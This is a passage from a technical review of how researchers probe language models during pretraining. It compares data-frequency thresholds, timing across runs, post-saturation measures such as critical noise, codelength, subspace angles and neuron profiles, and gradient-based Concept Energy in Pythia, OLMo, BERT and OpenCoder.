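One concept may become decodable before another because the training data contains more examples of it, not because it is easier to learn. This could be true even when the gap between their onsets is repeatable and measured on well-matched sentences. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined this explanation for facts in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, using 25 relations, such as those between a country and its capital or a musician and their instrument.

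They did not use ordinary probes. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let $s$ be the hidden state at "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let $o$ be the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". They approximated the computation between the two by a linear map,

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

and estimated $W$ and $b$ for each relation from the model's derivatives on eight examples. To test the map, they used it to edit the hidden state of one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score, and they treated a score above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear.

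Because OLMo's training data is public and its order is known, researchers could count how often each subject and object had appeared together before a given checkpoint. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms and compared the counts with causality at eight checkpoints. Causality correlated more strongly with these joint counts (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

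In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, causality was consistently high once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in the training data. The threshold was about 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and about 2,000 for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. In the OLMo models, it made little difference whether a relation reached its threshold early or late in training.

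If we take such a threshold literally, it predicts the date. Suppose that a relation needs $N$ co-occurrences and the data supplies $f$ of them per billion tokens. The linear map should then form after

$$T = \frac{N}{f} \ \text{billion tokens}$$

With $N = 1{,}000$, a relation that occurs 20 times per billion tokens would get a date of 50 billion tokens, and one that occurs twice per billion would get a date of 500 billion. By 2 trillion tokens, both would score near the ceiling, so timing would separate them but final accuracy would not. However, the dates would reflect only the tenfold difference in frequency, which anyone with access to the data could find by counting.

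The evidence for this is correlational. Nobody changed the frequency of a relation and retrained the model, and common relations may be easier for other reasons. The thresholds come from three models, and the team measured GPT-J only at the end of its training. The first OLMo checkpoint they used came after 41 billion tokens, when the most common relations already had high scores.

Frequency also can't explain every difference in timing. Nearly every sentence in the training data has normal word order, yet syntax had the latest onset of Reblitz-Richardson's four probes. Either syntax takes more examples to learn than vocabulary does, or his syntax test was harder to pass.

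The finished model also provides some of the information about frequency that timing does. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to predict how often an object, such as "The Beatles", appears in the training data. Its inputs included measures of the linear map's quality, and its predictions were within a factor of ten about 70 per cent of the time, roughly 30 percentage points better than a regression that used only the model's output. But the first regression was barely better than guessing the average when predicting how often a subject and object appear together.

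For open models, researchers could use the counts to plot probing accuracy against the number of relevant examples seen so far, rather than the training step. This would be a better axis because it would remove differences that come from frequency alone. If two concepts still had different onsets on this axis, that would be better evidence that one takes more examples to learn.

### When timing adds information

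Timing is most useful when concepts end with the same score but become decodable at different saved checkpoints. The 164 Python elements that Wilam studied don't meet this condition, since all of them scored near the ceiling at the first trained checkpoint.

Checkpoint spacing also limits what we can learn from the word categories in Pythia. He and colleagues found that all 35 categories became decodable by step 1,000 in the 160-million-parameter model. Pythia has only 12 saved checkpoints up to that step, so many of the categories must share an onset date, and more probing of the published models can't break these ties. Coarser sampling produces more ties. In a series like Wang and colleagues', where step numbers roughly double between checkpoints, two concepts get the same date at a given layer if their scores there rise fastest in the same interval.

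The dates when concepts become decodable also need to hold in another training run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied how much runs differ by training nine additional Pythia runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, varying the initial weights and the order of the data. They probed for seven properties, including parts of speech, names, sentiment and topic, and penalised complex probes to discourage memorisation.

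The curves were very consistent across runs. Scores began to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly until about step 10,000 and then mostly stayed level, except in the smallest models. This consistency suggests that the timing of a rise can be a stable property of a training setup. But most of the seven properties rose in the same period, so timing did little to separate them. Final scores differed more, at least between models of different sizes.

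Two of the ten runs of the largest model were outliers, with sudden spikes in training loss and unusual final accuracy on standard tests. A researcher with only one run might measure when concepts become decodable in an outlier without knowing it. Probing several small models takes little compute, so comparing runs to check for outliers is often practical.

Models from different families can also learn tasks in a similar order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used model outputs, not probes, to find when models first reached fixed accuracy levels on a set of simple tasks. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between their task orders averaged 0.81, where 1 means the same order.

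Agreement of this kind passes the first test but not the second. All the models were tested on the same tasks, so if a task's format made it easy, every model would learn it early, and the order would be highly repeatable but still reflect the test material. For probes, researchers can reduce this risk by choosing sentences with similar lexical floors and untrained baselines, or by dating each concept with a transfer test like Reblitz-Richardson's.

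Final accuracy cannot show the order in which a model acquired its skills. Two finished models could have identical scores on a composite task and its components even if only one of them had acquired the components first. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* reports that composite tasks most often emerged after their components. It also used models' internal representations to predict the learning curves of held-out simple composite tasks, and the predictions explained 68 to 84 per cent of the variance.

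## Measures that keep changing after accuracy has levelled off

Probe accuracy stops changing once a probe classifies nearly every held-out example correctly, even if the hidden states are still changing. Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls on. It does not measure how far the example lies from the boundary, how much data the probe needed to find that boundary, the boundary's orientation, or which units in the model respond to the concept. Researchers have measured each of these to try to follow a concept through the rest of training.

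### Critical noise

Reblitz-Richardson measures how much random noise it takes to spoil a working probe. He fits a probe to each layer in the usual way. He then adds a random value to every number in the test sentences' hidden states, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and scores the same probe again. The critical noise of layer $\ell$ is the smallest $\sigma$ that pushes accuracy below 0.6:

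$$\sigma^*_\ell = \min\{\sigma \in S : A(f_\ell,\ h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the probe, $A$ is its accuracy and $S$ is a fixed grid of noise levels. The grid was originally 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, but many late layers still scored above 0.6 at 10, so he added 30 and 100. A layer that stays above 0.6 at every level gets the highest value on the grid.

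A little algebra shows what this measures for a linear probe. Only the part of the noise that lies along the probe's direction can change its score. An example at distance $m$ from the boundary therefore stays on the correct side with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every example lay at the same distance, accuracy would fall to 0.6 when

$$\Phi(m/\sigma) = 0.6, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma^* = \frac{m}{0.253} \approx 4m$$

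Critical noise is thus roughly four times the typical distance from the boundary. It also increases if the model encodes a concept redundantly. Repeating the same cue in four numbers of the hidden state instead of one doubles both the distance and the critical noise.

For the probe that detects moral words in OLMo 2, the averages over all 16 layers were as follows, with separate averages for the early and late layers:

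| Step | Accuracy | Critical noise | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | 0.52 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.731 | 9.12 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.31 | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.44 | 3.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.56 | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.69 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, accuracy stayed near 0.95 while critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the model encoded moral words less and less securely for most of the period studied.

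The grid makes these numbers rough. Each level is about three times the one below, so a small change in a layer may triple its value or have no effect. High values also dominate a plain average. One layer moving from 30 to 100 adds 4.4 to the average over 16 layers, while one moving from 0.1 to 1 adds 0.06. Any layer whose accuracy is below 0.6 without noise is assigned the lowest level, 0.1. Part of the early rise in critical noise therefore only reflects the rise in accuracy, as Reblitz-Richardson notes.

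### The correction for scale

A more serious problem is that $\sigma$ is an absolute amount, while the hidden states differ in size. In this model, the root-mean-square (RMS) value of the numbers in a hidden state rises from 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. Noise of 0.3 is therefore more than twice the RMS value in the early layers but only about a third of it in the late ones. Doubling every number in the hidden states would double each example's distance from the boundary, and hence the critical noise, without making the concept any easier to separate.

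Reblitz-Richardson found this problem and corrected for it. He rescaled the hidden states at every layer and checkpoint to an RMS of 1, refitted the probes and added the noise again. Average critical noise was then essentially flat, at 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. The correction removed most of the apparent change in the raw measure after saturation.

Rescaling also removes most of the difference between layers. In raw units, late layers tolerated 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but after rescaling the ratio stayed near 2. He doesn't claim that the remaining difference is real, because the noise has the same strength in every direction, whereas hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, and this pattern differs between layers.

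The compositional moral sentences gave a similar result. After accuracy had levelled off, raw critical noise fell from 6.6 to 1.8, while the rescaled value rose from 4.1 to 5.9. He had also tested the raw decline with a rule fixed in advance, which counted the decline as real if the average over four splits of the data dropped by at least 1.0 between steps 7,000 and 30,000, and by more than the standard deviation between splits. The decline passed, with a drop of 2.19 against a larger standard deviation of 0.84, but repeating a measurement on new splits can't expose an artefact that affects every split in the same way.

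He advises using rescaled values to compare layers and raw values within a single layer, including when comparing that layer across checkpoints. His own results cast doubt on using raw values across checkpoints. If the layers' scales had stayed fixed during training, rescaling would have changed the height of the averaged curve but would hardly have turned a fourfold decline into a flat line. The hidden states themselves most likely shrank between steps 4,000 and 36,000, so rescaling seems safer across checkpoints too.

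In the larger OLMo 3 model, raw critical noise rose instead, from 2.91 with random weights to 5.29 at step 353,000 and 6.19 at step 1.4 million. These values come from five checkpoints and the original grid, without rescaling, so they don't show whether the concept became more secure. Critical noise may be more useful for comparing models of similar scale, as in his comparison of copies fine-tuned on three different corpora.

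### The probe's margin

Since critical noise mostly reflects distance from the boundary, a researcher could skip the noise and record the distance directly. Wilam did this for his probes of Python elements, whose accuracy had reached its ceiling by the first trained checkpoint. The median margin on held-out programs, in the probe's own units, was:

| Tokens of training | Median margin |
|---|---|
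| 0 | 3.2 |
| 4.19 billion | 13.8 |
| 83.9 billion | 16.5 |
| 2,034 billion | 14.8 |

The margin rose between the first two trained checkpoints for 128 of the 164 elements and fell between the second and third for 149. Random error is unlikely to produce such consistency. Still, the 20 per cent rise and 10 per cent fall are small compared with the fourfold increase before the first trained checkpoint. Because there are only three trained checkpoints, the margin could have peaked almost anywhere between the first and the last.

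A probe's scores also have no fixed unit. Doubling its weights and constant term doubles every score but leaves every prediction unchanged. If a probe already separates its fitting examples perfectly, larger weights keep improving the fit, so their final size depends on the penalty for large weights or on when the fitting stops. The size of the hidden states also affects the scores. Part of the rise and fall could therefore come from the fitting procedure, even with the same settings at every checkpoint.

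### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs far more examples. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a score that accounts for this difference by treating probing as a problem of sending labels in as few bits as possible.

Suppose a sender has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver has only the hidden states. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability of $p$, an ideal code can send that label in $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and one with probability 0.87 takes 0.2 bits. If the probe is confidently wrong and gives the correct label a probability of only 0.05, the label takes 4.3 bits.

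The receiver doesn't start with a fitted probe, so a fair count has to include the cost of supplying one. The online code does this without sending any weights. The sender transmits a small first portion of the labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides then fit the same probe to that portion, using the same settings and random seed, and the sender uses it to encode the next portion. They refit the probe on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The total is

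$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

where portion $i$ ends at example $t_i$, the last of the $S$ portions ends the dataset, and $\theta_i$ is the probe fitted to the first $t_i$ examples. Voita and Titov ended their first portion at 0.1 per cent of the data and roughly doubled the total each time.

In an invented example with 800 labels of two kinds, probes A and B predict different concepts. Both reach 95 per cent accuracy on held-out examples once fitted to all 800 labels.

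| Examples sent | Bits per label, probe A | Bits per label, probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **250 bits** | **390 bits** |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. Probe A saves far more bits than probe B because it predicts well after 100 examples, whereas probe B needs 400. Accuracy after fitting on the full dataset doesn't show this difference.

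Voita and Titov trained nonlinear probes with two hidden layers to predict parts of speech from the ELMo language model. Accuracy was 97.5 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 97.3 per cent on its second, but the online codelengths were 96,000 and 115,000 bits. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of the two layers by accuracy, while their codelengths stayed clearly apart for all five seeds.

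Codelength also revealed memorisation that was not apparent from accuracy. On ELMo's starting word vectors, the probe scored higher on randomly assigned control labels (96.3 per cent) than on the real tags (93.7 per cent). But the control labels took 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the real tags, because the probe had to learn each word's label separately.

The variational code sends the probe's weights explicitly. It treats each weight as uncertain and adds the cost of describing the weights to the cost of the labels:

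$$L = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, r)}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\Big[\textstyle\sum_j -\log_2 p(y_j \mid h_j, w)\Big]}_{\text{labels}}$$

Here $w$ is the probe's weights, $r$ is a distribution over them that both sides agree on in advance, and $q$ is the distribution after fitting. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as $q$ moves away from $r$ and becomes more precise, so a weight that only needs a rough value adds few bits. This code gave 85,000 and 103,000 bits for the same two ELMo layers, close to the online results.

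A short code only shows that the labels are easy to learn from the hidden states. The probe may be learning them from word cues, so codelength still needs a lexical or untrained baseline. When Voita and Titov randomised ELMo's upper layers but kept its trained word vectors, part-of-speech accuracy on the first layer fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, while the online code grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. Codelength therefore makes the benefit of training easier to see, but it doesn't show what the trained layer has learned. It also increases with the number of examples, so comparing concepts requires datasets of equal size or dividing each codelength by the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe.

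### Codelength and angles in BERT

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) applied the variational code throughout training. They studied five MultiBERTs, which are BERT models trained for two million steps from different random initial weights. The earliest trained checkpoints come from step 20,000, by which time scores on many tasks had levelled off, so the team trained the models again from the same initial weights and saved 29 earlier checkpoints for each. They fitted 2,610 probes across nine tasks and 290 checkpoints.

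Each probe was a single linear map from a weighted mix of the layers to the labels. The team recorded macro-F1 and the codelength as a share of its value on the untrained model. By F1, the tasks improved in this order:

| Task | Improvement in F1 |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech, topic | Over 90 per cent of the final score by about step 10,000 |
| Semantic tags (the type of meaning a word has) | Similar, but with more variation |
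| Syntactic dependencies, coreference | Largest gains by step 10,000, levelling off around step 100,000 |
| Named entities | Still rising after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment, inference between two sentences | Early rise, then a small second rise after step 100,000 |
| Question answering | Some improvement after step 100,000, but mostly near chance |

Most of the gains came between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 0.5 per cent of training. Topic was among the earliest tasks, perhaps because individual words often indicate a text's topic, so the order doesn't simply run from syntax to meaning. The nine tasks also come from datasets with different labels and formats, so the order could partly reflect the tests, as could the orders found in ALBERT and RoBERTa.

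Codelength for parts of speech kept falling after F1 had levelled off. For coreference, question answering and sentence inference, codelength fell steadily while F1 improved little. These concepts were evidently becoming easier for a linear probe to learn.

Splitting an average by class can also reveal late changes, without any new measure. F1 for nouns kept rising after step 10,000, when most other parts of speech had levelled off. Among named entities, scores for people and organisations improved late, but those for times and numbers did not. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute this to the model learning small closed groups, such as pronouns, early, while it keeps encountering more names and things.

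The team also measured how the probes' directions changed. A probe with several labels has several directions, which together span a subspace of the hidden states. To compare probes $A$ and $B$, they took perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace, as the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and computed

$$\text{angles} = \arccos\left(\text{singular values of } Q_A^\top Q_B\right)$$

If each probe has only one direction, this is the ordinary angle between the two directions, ignoring their signs. 0 degrees means the directions coincide, and 90 degrees means they are perpendicular. Rescaling all the hidden states by the same factor doesn't rotate a direction, so angles avoid the main problem with critical noise.

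Subspaces shifted sharply after the first 100 steps. They turned by about 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and by 5 to 20 degrees by the end of training, so the probes kept turning after F1 had levelled off. But the later checkpoints were about 100 times further apart on average, so the turning per step slowed much more than the turning per checkpoint.

The directions also depended heavily on the model's initial weights. At the same training step, probes for the same task were more than 80 degrees apart in models with different initial weights, although F1 hardly differed. They were only about 60 degrees apart in models with the same initial weights and slightly different training text. A frozen probe from one training run would therefore be of little use in a run with different initial weights.

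The angle between probes from two checkpoints needs a baseline, because two probes fitted to different examples at the same checkpoint will also differ somewhat in direction. This difference can be large when many boundaries separate the examples almost equally well, which is often the case once accuracy is near its ceiling. Only an angle larger than this baseline is evidence that the model has changed.

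The layers where the probes found the most information varied much less across runs. The team summarised depth as an average layer number, weighted by how much the probe used each layer. For all tasks, this average dropped into the lower half of the network early in training, then climbed until about step 10,000. The averages for different tasks then diverged until around step 500,000, with topic settling in lower layers, syntax in the middle, and sentiment and sentence inference higher up. This familiar ordering formed long after most of the gain in F1.

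The team also fine-tuned the whole model from five of the checkpoints, as a check that didn't rely on frozen hidden states. For most tasks, the gains from starting at a later checkpoint were largest between steps 1,000 and 20,000, which fits the timing found with the probes. The results cover only BERT. The team tried several larger published models, but scores had already converged at the earliest available checkpoint.

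### Mutual information in Amber

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, probed all 360 Amber checkpoints for five concepts related to trustworthiness:

- Reliability: whether an answer to a question is true.
- Toxicity: whether a statement about a minority group is toxic.
- Privacy: whether a sentence shows awareness of privacy.
- Fairness: whether a sentence avoids stereotypes.
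- Robustness: whether someone has randomly changed the case of 5 per cent of the letters.

One study fitted a linear probe to the last token's hidden state in each of 32 layers at each of 360 checkpoints, or 11,520 probes per concept. Accuracy rose early in training, so the concepts became linearly separable early, and it then fluctuated for the rest of the run. The middle layers scored highest. The robustness probe, however, can succeed just by detecting odd capital letters, so its accuracy is very little evidence about trustworthiness.

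To look beyond accuracy, the team turned to mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X,Y) = \int\!\!\int p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\,dx\,dy$$

Let $T$ be the hidden state at some layer, $X$ the hidden state at the first layer, which stands in for the input, and $Y$ the label. The team tracked $I(T,X)$ and $I(T,Y)$. Both rose at first, and then $I(T,X)$ fell for a much longer period while $I(T,Y)$ kept rising. The team calls these phases fitting and compression, following Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who described them in 2017 for other neural networks. In this account, the model first takes in information of every kind and then discards what is irrelevant to the label.

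Qian and colleagues found the two phases in a new model, not in the 360 published checkpoints. They trained it from random weights on the text used for Amber's first checkpoint, about 0.3 per cent of Amber's training data, and saved it more often. The phases therefore describe the beginning of training, when accuracy was probably still rising, rather than the long plateau afterwards.

Mutual information is very hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of dimensions. The team therefore used a substitute, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). In its standard form, one computes a table $K$ of similarities between every pair of sentences based on $T$, and a second table $L$ based on $X$ or $Y$. Then

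$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

where $n$ is the number of sentences, $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, and $H$ subtracts the averages from the tables. HSIC is high if sentences that are similar in one table tend to be similar in the other. It isn't measured in bits, and its value depends on how one defines similarity. If the similarity function has a fixed width, HSIC can change just because the hidden states have grown or shrunk.

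There is also a more basic reason to dispute such curves. Once training stops at a checkpoint, the model computes each hidden state from the sentence without any randomness. Take a dataset of $N$ equally likely sentences, half with each label, and assume that no two produce the same hidden state at any layer. The hidden state then identifies the sentence exactly, so

$$I(T,X) = \log_2 N, \qquad I(T,Y) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

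at every checkpoint. With 1,024 sentences these values are 10 bits and 1 bit, whether the weights are random or fully trained. The true mutual information on such a dataset neither rises nor falls. Qian and colleagues put both quantities near zero at the start of training because a random model fails to preserve the relevant information. But different sentences normally have different hidden states in a random model too.

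The curves are better understood as describing how the sentences are arranged. During the second phase, sentences with the same label may move closer together, while the similarities between sentences at the first layer matter less. This change would help a linear probe, but it doesn't mean that the model has lost information about its input.

### Concept profiles

Wilam drops the fitted probe altogether and measures how individual units in the model respond to a concept. He reads the 147,456 units inside OpenCoder's feed-forward networks, which he calls neurons. For the `for` loop, he uses the same two sets of programs as for his probes: set A, where "for" begins a loop, and set B, where it appears in another role. He adds a set C of ordinary Python code to measure each neuron's usual behaviour. A neuron's entry in the profile is

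$$\text{profile} = \operatorname{mean}_A(z) - \operatorname{mean}_B(z), \qquad z = \frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

where $x$ is the neuron's activation at the element's first token. The mean $\mu_0$ and spread $\sigma_0$ come from set C, and from comparable places only, meaning tokens of the same class (such as keywords) in the same fifth of the program. An entry of 2 means that the neuron's response to a loop exceeds its response to the word in other roles by twice its usual spread.

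To calibrate the profile, Wilam generates the programs twice, with the same eight basic patterns but new names and surroundings. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between the two profiles, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. Wilam uses this distance as the unit of noise and counts a difference between two checkpoints only if it is larger.

He also runs nine checks before using the profiles. Two of them can rule out a reading altogether. One computes a false profile after shuffling the A and B labels, and the other computes one from two halves of the same set. On the 31 elements he tested this way, the real profile was at least about six times as large as the 95th percentile of either false profile.

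The profiles show how similar two concepts are, even when the probe separates them almost perfectly. Probes can tell "for" in a loop from "for" in a comprehension, but their accuracy shows only that the model treats the two differently. Wilam compared the 5 per cent of neurons that respond most to each use and found that about a quarter were the same. Two random sets would share 5 per cent, and sets from two different samples of loop programs share 87 per cent. The two uses therefore have a little in common inside the model.

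The profiles also keep changing during training. Between the first two trained checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, the median profile changed by 8.6 noise units. By 83.9 billion tokens, it was still changing by 3.6 units per 1,000 steps, even though probe accuracy had been at its ceiling throughout.

These neurons also came to matter more for the model's predictions. Wilam set each element's top 5 per cent of neurons to zero and measured the model's loss at places where Python's grammar fixes the next token. Across 16 elements, the median loss rose by 0.06 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) more than it did for random sets of neurons at 4.19 billion tokens, by 0.25 at 83.9 billion and by 0.40 at the end. This is good evidence that something about a concept can change long after a probe has reached its ceiling. The evidence is weaker for individual elements than for the group, since only eight of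 the 16 showed a clear effect at either of the two later checkpoints.

The size of a profile is harder to interpret. Between the first and last trained checkpoints, the profile for the `for` loop fell from 184.5 to 96.0 in raw units but rose from 239.6 to 251.5 in standardised units. The neurons' usual spread $\sigma_0$ had shrunk during training, which inflated the standardised values. Wilam therefore uses raw values for size and standardised values only for identifying neurons. But if activations were shrinking in general, the fall in raw size isn't specific to loops.

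The choice of neurons also depends on the method. With coarser groups of comparable places, the top 5 per cent of neurons overlapped the original selection by only 73 to 87 per cent. Changing the mix of code around the elements moved the median profile by about 2.3 noise units. This doesn't create false changes over time, because every checkpoint receives the same programs, but each profile is specific to the mix of programs used. The noise unit is too small for judging the reliability of a result, since both draws use the same eight patterns, so Wilam resamples the patterns to get error bars.

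These results all come from one code model and one programming language. The method also requires someone to name the concept beforehand, unlike crosscoders, which are networks trained without labels to find features shared between checkpoints.

### Choosing between the measures

| Measure | What it adds to accuracy | Main artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Critical noise | How much disturbance the probe tolerates | The hidden states change in size |
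| Probe margin | How far examples lie from the boundary | Scores depend on the size of the probe's weights and of the hidden states |
| Codelength | How much data or how complex a probe the concept requires | Word cues also give short codes |
| Angle between probes | Whether the concept's direction has moved | Refitting alone can turn the probe |
| HSIC, as a stand-in for mutual information | How the arrangement of examples relates to input and labels | The value depends on the similarity function |
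| Concept profile | Which neurons respond, and how much two concepts share | The choice of programs and of the neurons' reference level |

Two quick checks would catch several of these problems. The first is to multiply all hidden states by a constant and repeat the measurement, since any change in the result must come from scale. The second is to measure one checkpoint twice with different examples, which shows how much the result varies when the model stays the same. Wilam builds the second check into his noise unit, and it would be just as useful for angles and codelengths.

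Codelength and concept profiles currently have the best support for following one concept after its accuracy has levelled off. Codelength is easier to adopt because the online version needs only an ordinary probe, refitted on growing portions of the data. Profiles take far more preparation, but they identify neurons that a researcher can remove to test their effect. The distance between examples and the probe's boundary seems to change much less, judging by the rescaled critical noise in OLMo 2 and the margins in OpenCoder.

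A measure without a ceiling isn't automatically better at telling concepts apart. Obvious word cues in the test sentences will probably move the examples further from the boundary and shorten the code, so these measures can mislead in the same way as onset dates. To limit this effect, Wilam matched the program text surrounding the word in his two sets of programs, but the matching fell short of his own target for eight kinds of compound statement.

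## Whether loss gradients change before decodability and behaviour

A probe's curve shows when a concept becomes easier to decode, but not whether training is acting on the concept then. Wang and colleagues tried to measure this using the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. They hypothesised that the loss becomes especially sensitive to a concept's directions before the biggest improvements in the concept's probe or the model's behaviour. The idea comes partly from small networks trained on arithmetic, which gradually formed internal structure before their test accuracy suddenly jumped.

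### Calculating Concept Energy

The gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden state is a vector $g$ of the same length as the hidden state. It points in the direction where a small change to the hidden state would raise the loss fastest. Training uses these gradients to compute how to adjust the weights of earlier layers. Concept Energy measures how concentrated the gradients are along a concept's directions.

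The directions come from the weights of a probe, refitted at every layer and checkpoint. Adding the same vector to every row of the weight matrix $W$ changes all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between rows matter. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the average row from each row, and for $C$ labels the resulting rows span at most $C-1$ dimensions. A probe for 16 parts of speech gives a 15-dimensional subspace, while a regression probe gives a single direction. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace.

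The next step is to compute the average gradient outer product:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top$$

Here $N$ is the number of sampled positions, up to eight from each of 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. For any unit vector $u$, the number $u^\top G u$ is the average squared size of the gradient along $u$. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan and Beaglehole (2022) conjectured that networks learn features by giving more weight to directions along which $u^\top G u$ is large. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) proposes a different account, derived from first principles. Concept Energy can be calculated whichever account is right, but the conjecture is one reason to expect $G$ to be informative about learning.

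The share of gradient energy inside the concept's subspace is

$$\pi = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(U^\top G U)}{\mathrm{tr}(G)}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ again sums a matrix's diagonal. A larger subspace captures more energy by chance. If the hidden state has $d$ dimensions, a random subspace of $k$ dimensions captures a share of $k/d$ on average. Wang and colleagues divide by this share and take the logarithm, and call the result Optimization Engagement:

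$$\mathrm{OE} = \log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

Suppose a 10-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional hidden state holds 4 per cent of the gradient energy. A random subspace of that size would hold 1 per cent on average, so the ratio is 4 and its base-2 logarithm is 2.

Finally, they repeat the calculation for a control probe, fitted to random labels for each word, and subtract:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{OE}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{OE}_{\text{control}}$$

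If the control subspace in the example holds 2 per cent of the energy, its log ratio is 1 and the Concept Energy is $2 - 1 = 1$. The two subspaces have the same number of dimensions, so the random baseline cancels and Concept Energy is $\log_2(\pi_{\text{real}}/\pi_{\text{control}})$. A value of 1 means the real probe's directions hold twice as much gradient energy as the control's.

The subtraction makes Concept Energy less sensitive to how well the probe fits. When Wang and colleagues fitted part-of-speech probes to between 1/4 and 1/64 of the data, peak Optimization Engagement was 1.7 to 3.1 times its value with the full data, while peak Concept Energy was 0.98 to 1.14 times its full-data value.

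### Sensitivity, learning and use

Concept Energy can be high even when training isn't pushing the hidden states in one consistent direction, because it averages squared gradients. If the gradient along a direction is +1 at half the positions and −1 at the other half, the average gradient is 0 but the average squared gradient is 1. The measure is also relative, so a concept's share can rise when gradients along other directions shrink, even if those along its own directions are unchanged.

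Concept Energy can also be positive when the concept's directions hold no more energy than random ones. In the two tasks that measured a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the sentence, Optimization Engagement was close to zero or negative. Concept Energy was still mostly positive because the control's value was lower.

Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept. For example, a probe for plural subjects might find a direction that also reflects word frequency, and the loss might be sensitive to that direction only because of frequency. The gradients also come from ordinary text, where most sampled predictions have little to do with the concept.

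### Results for 12 concepts

The team calculated Concept Energy at 19 checkpoints of the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The 12 tasks cover five word statistics, four kinds of syntactic information and three kinds of meaning, such as whether a name refers to a person or a place.

During the first 32 steps, Concept Energy was positive in 59 per cent of the larger model's measurements, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. From step 64 onwards, it was positive in 90 per cent. Most values were modest. For parts of speech in the smaller model, the median from step 64 onwards was 0.38, which means the real probe's directions contained about 1.3 times as much gradient energy as the control's.

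For each layer, the team recorded when Concept Energy reached its first clear peak and when the probe's selectivity rose most steeply, then averaged each of these times over the layers. The energy peak came first for 11 of the 12 tasks in the smaller model and for 9 in the larger one. For parts of speech, the two events coincided in the smaller model, and the energy peak came slightly later in the larger one.

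The size of the lead varied widely. In the smaller model, energy for syntactic relations, names and noun meanings led by factors of 1.5 to 1.8 in training steps, less than the gap between neighbouring checkpoints. For verb meanings, it led by a factor of nearly 60.

Using the probe's raw score instead of selectivity hardly changes the counts, which become 10 of 12 in both models. Leaving out the two syntactic tasks with negative selectivity also makes little difference, since energy still comes first in 9 of the remaining 10 tasks in the smaller model and 8 of 10 in the larger one. But the 12 tasks are not independent, because they all share the same matrix $G$ at a given layer and checkpoint, and several of the word statistics overlap. Wang and colleagues ran no formal significance tests.

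### How the dating rules affect the order

The result depends heavily on how one dates Concept Energy. Besides the first clear peak, the team tried the checkpoint with the highest value and the half-area point. The half-area point is the step at which the area under the positive part of the curve, plotted against log training time, reaches half its total.

| Date used for Concept Energy | Pythia-410M: earlier / together / later | Pythia-1B: earlier / together / later |
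|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest value | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of total area | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

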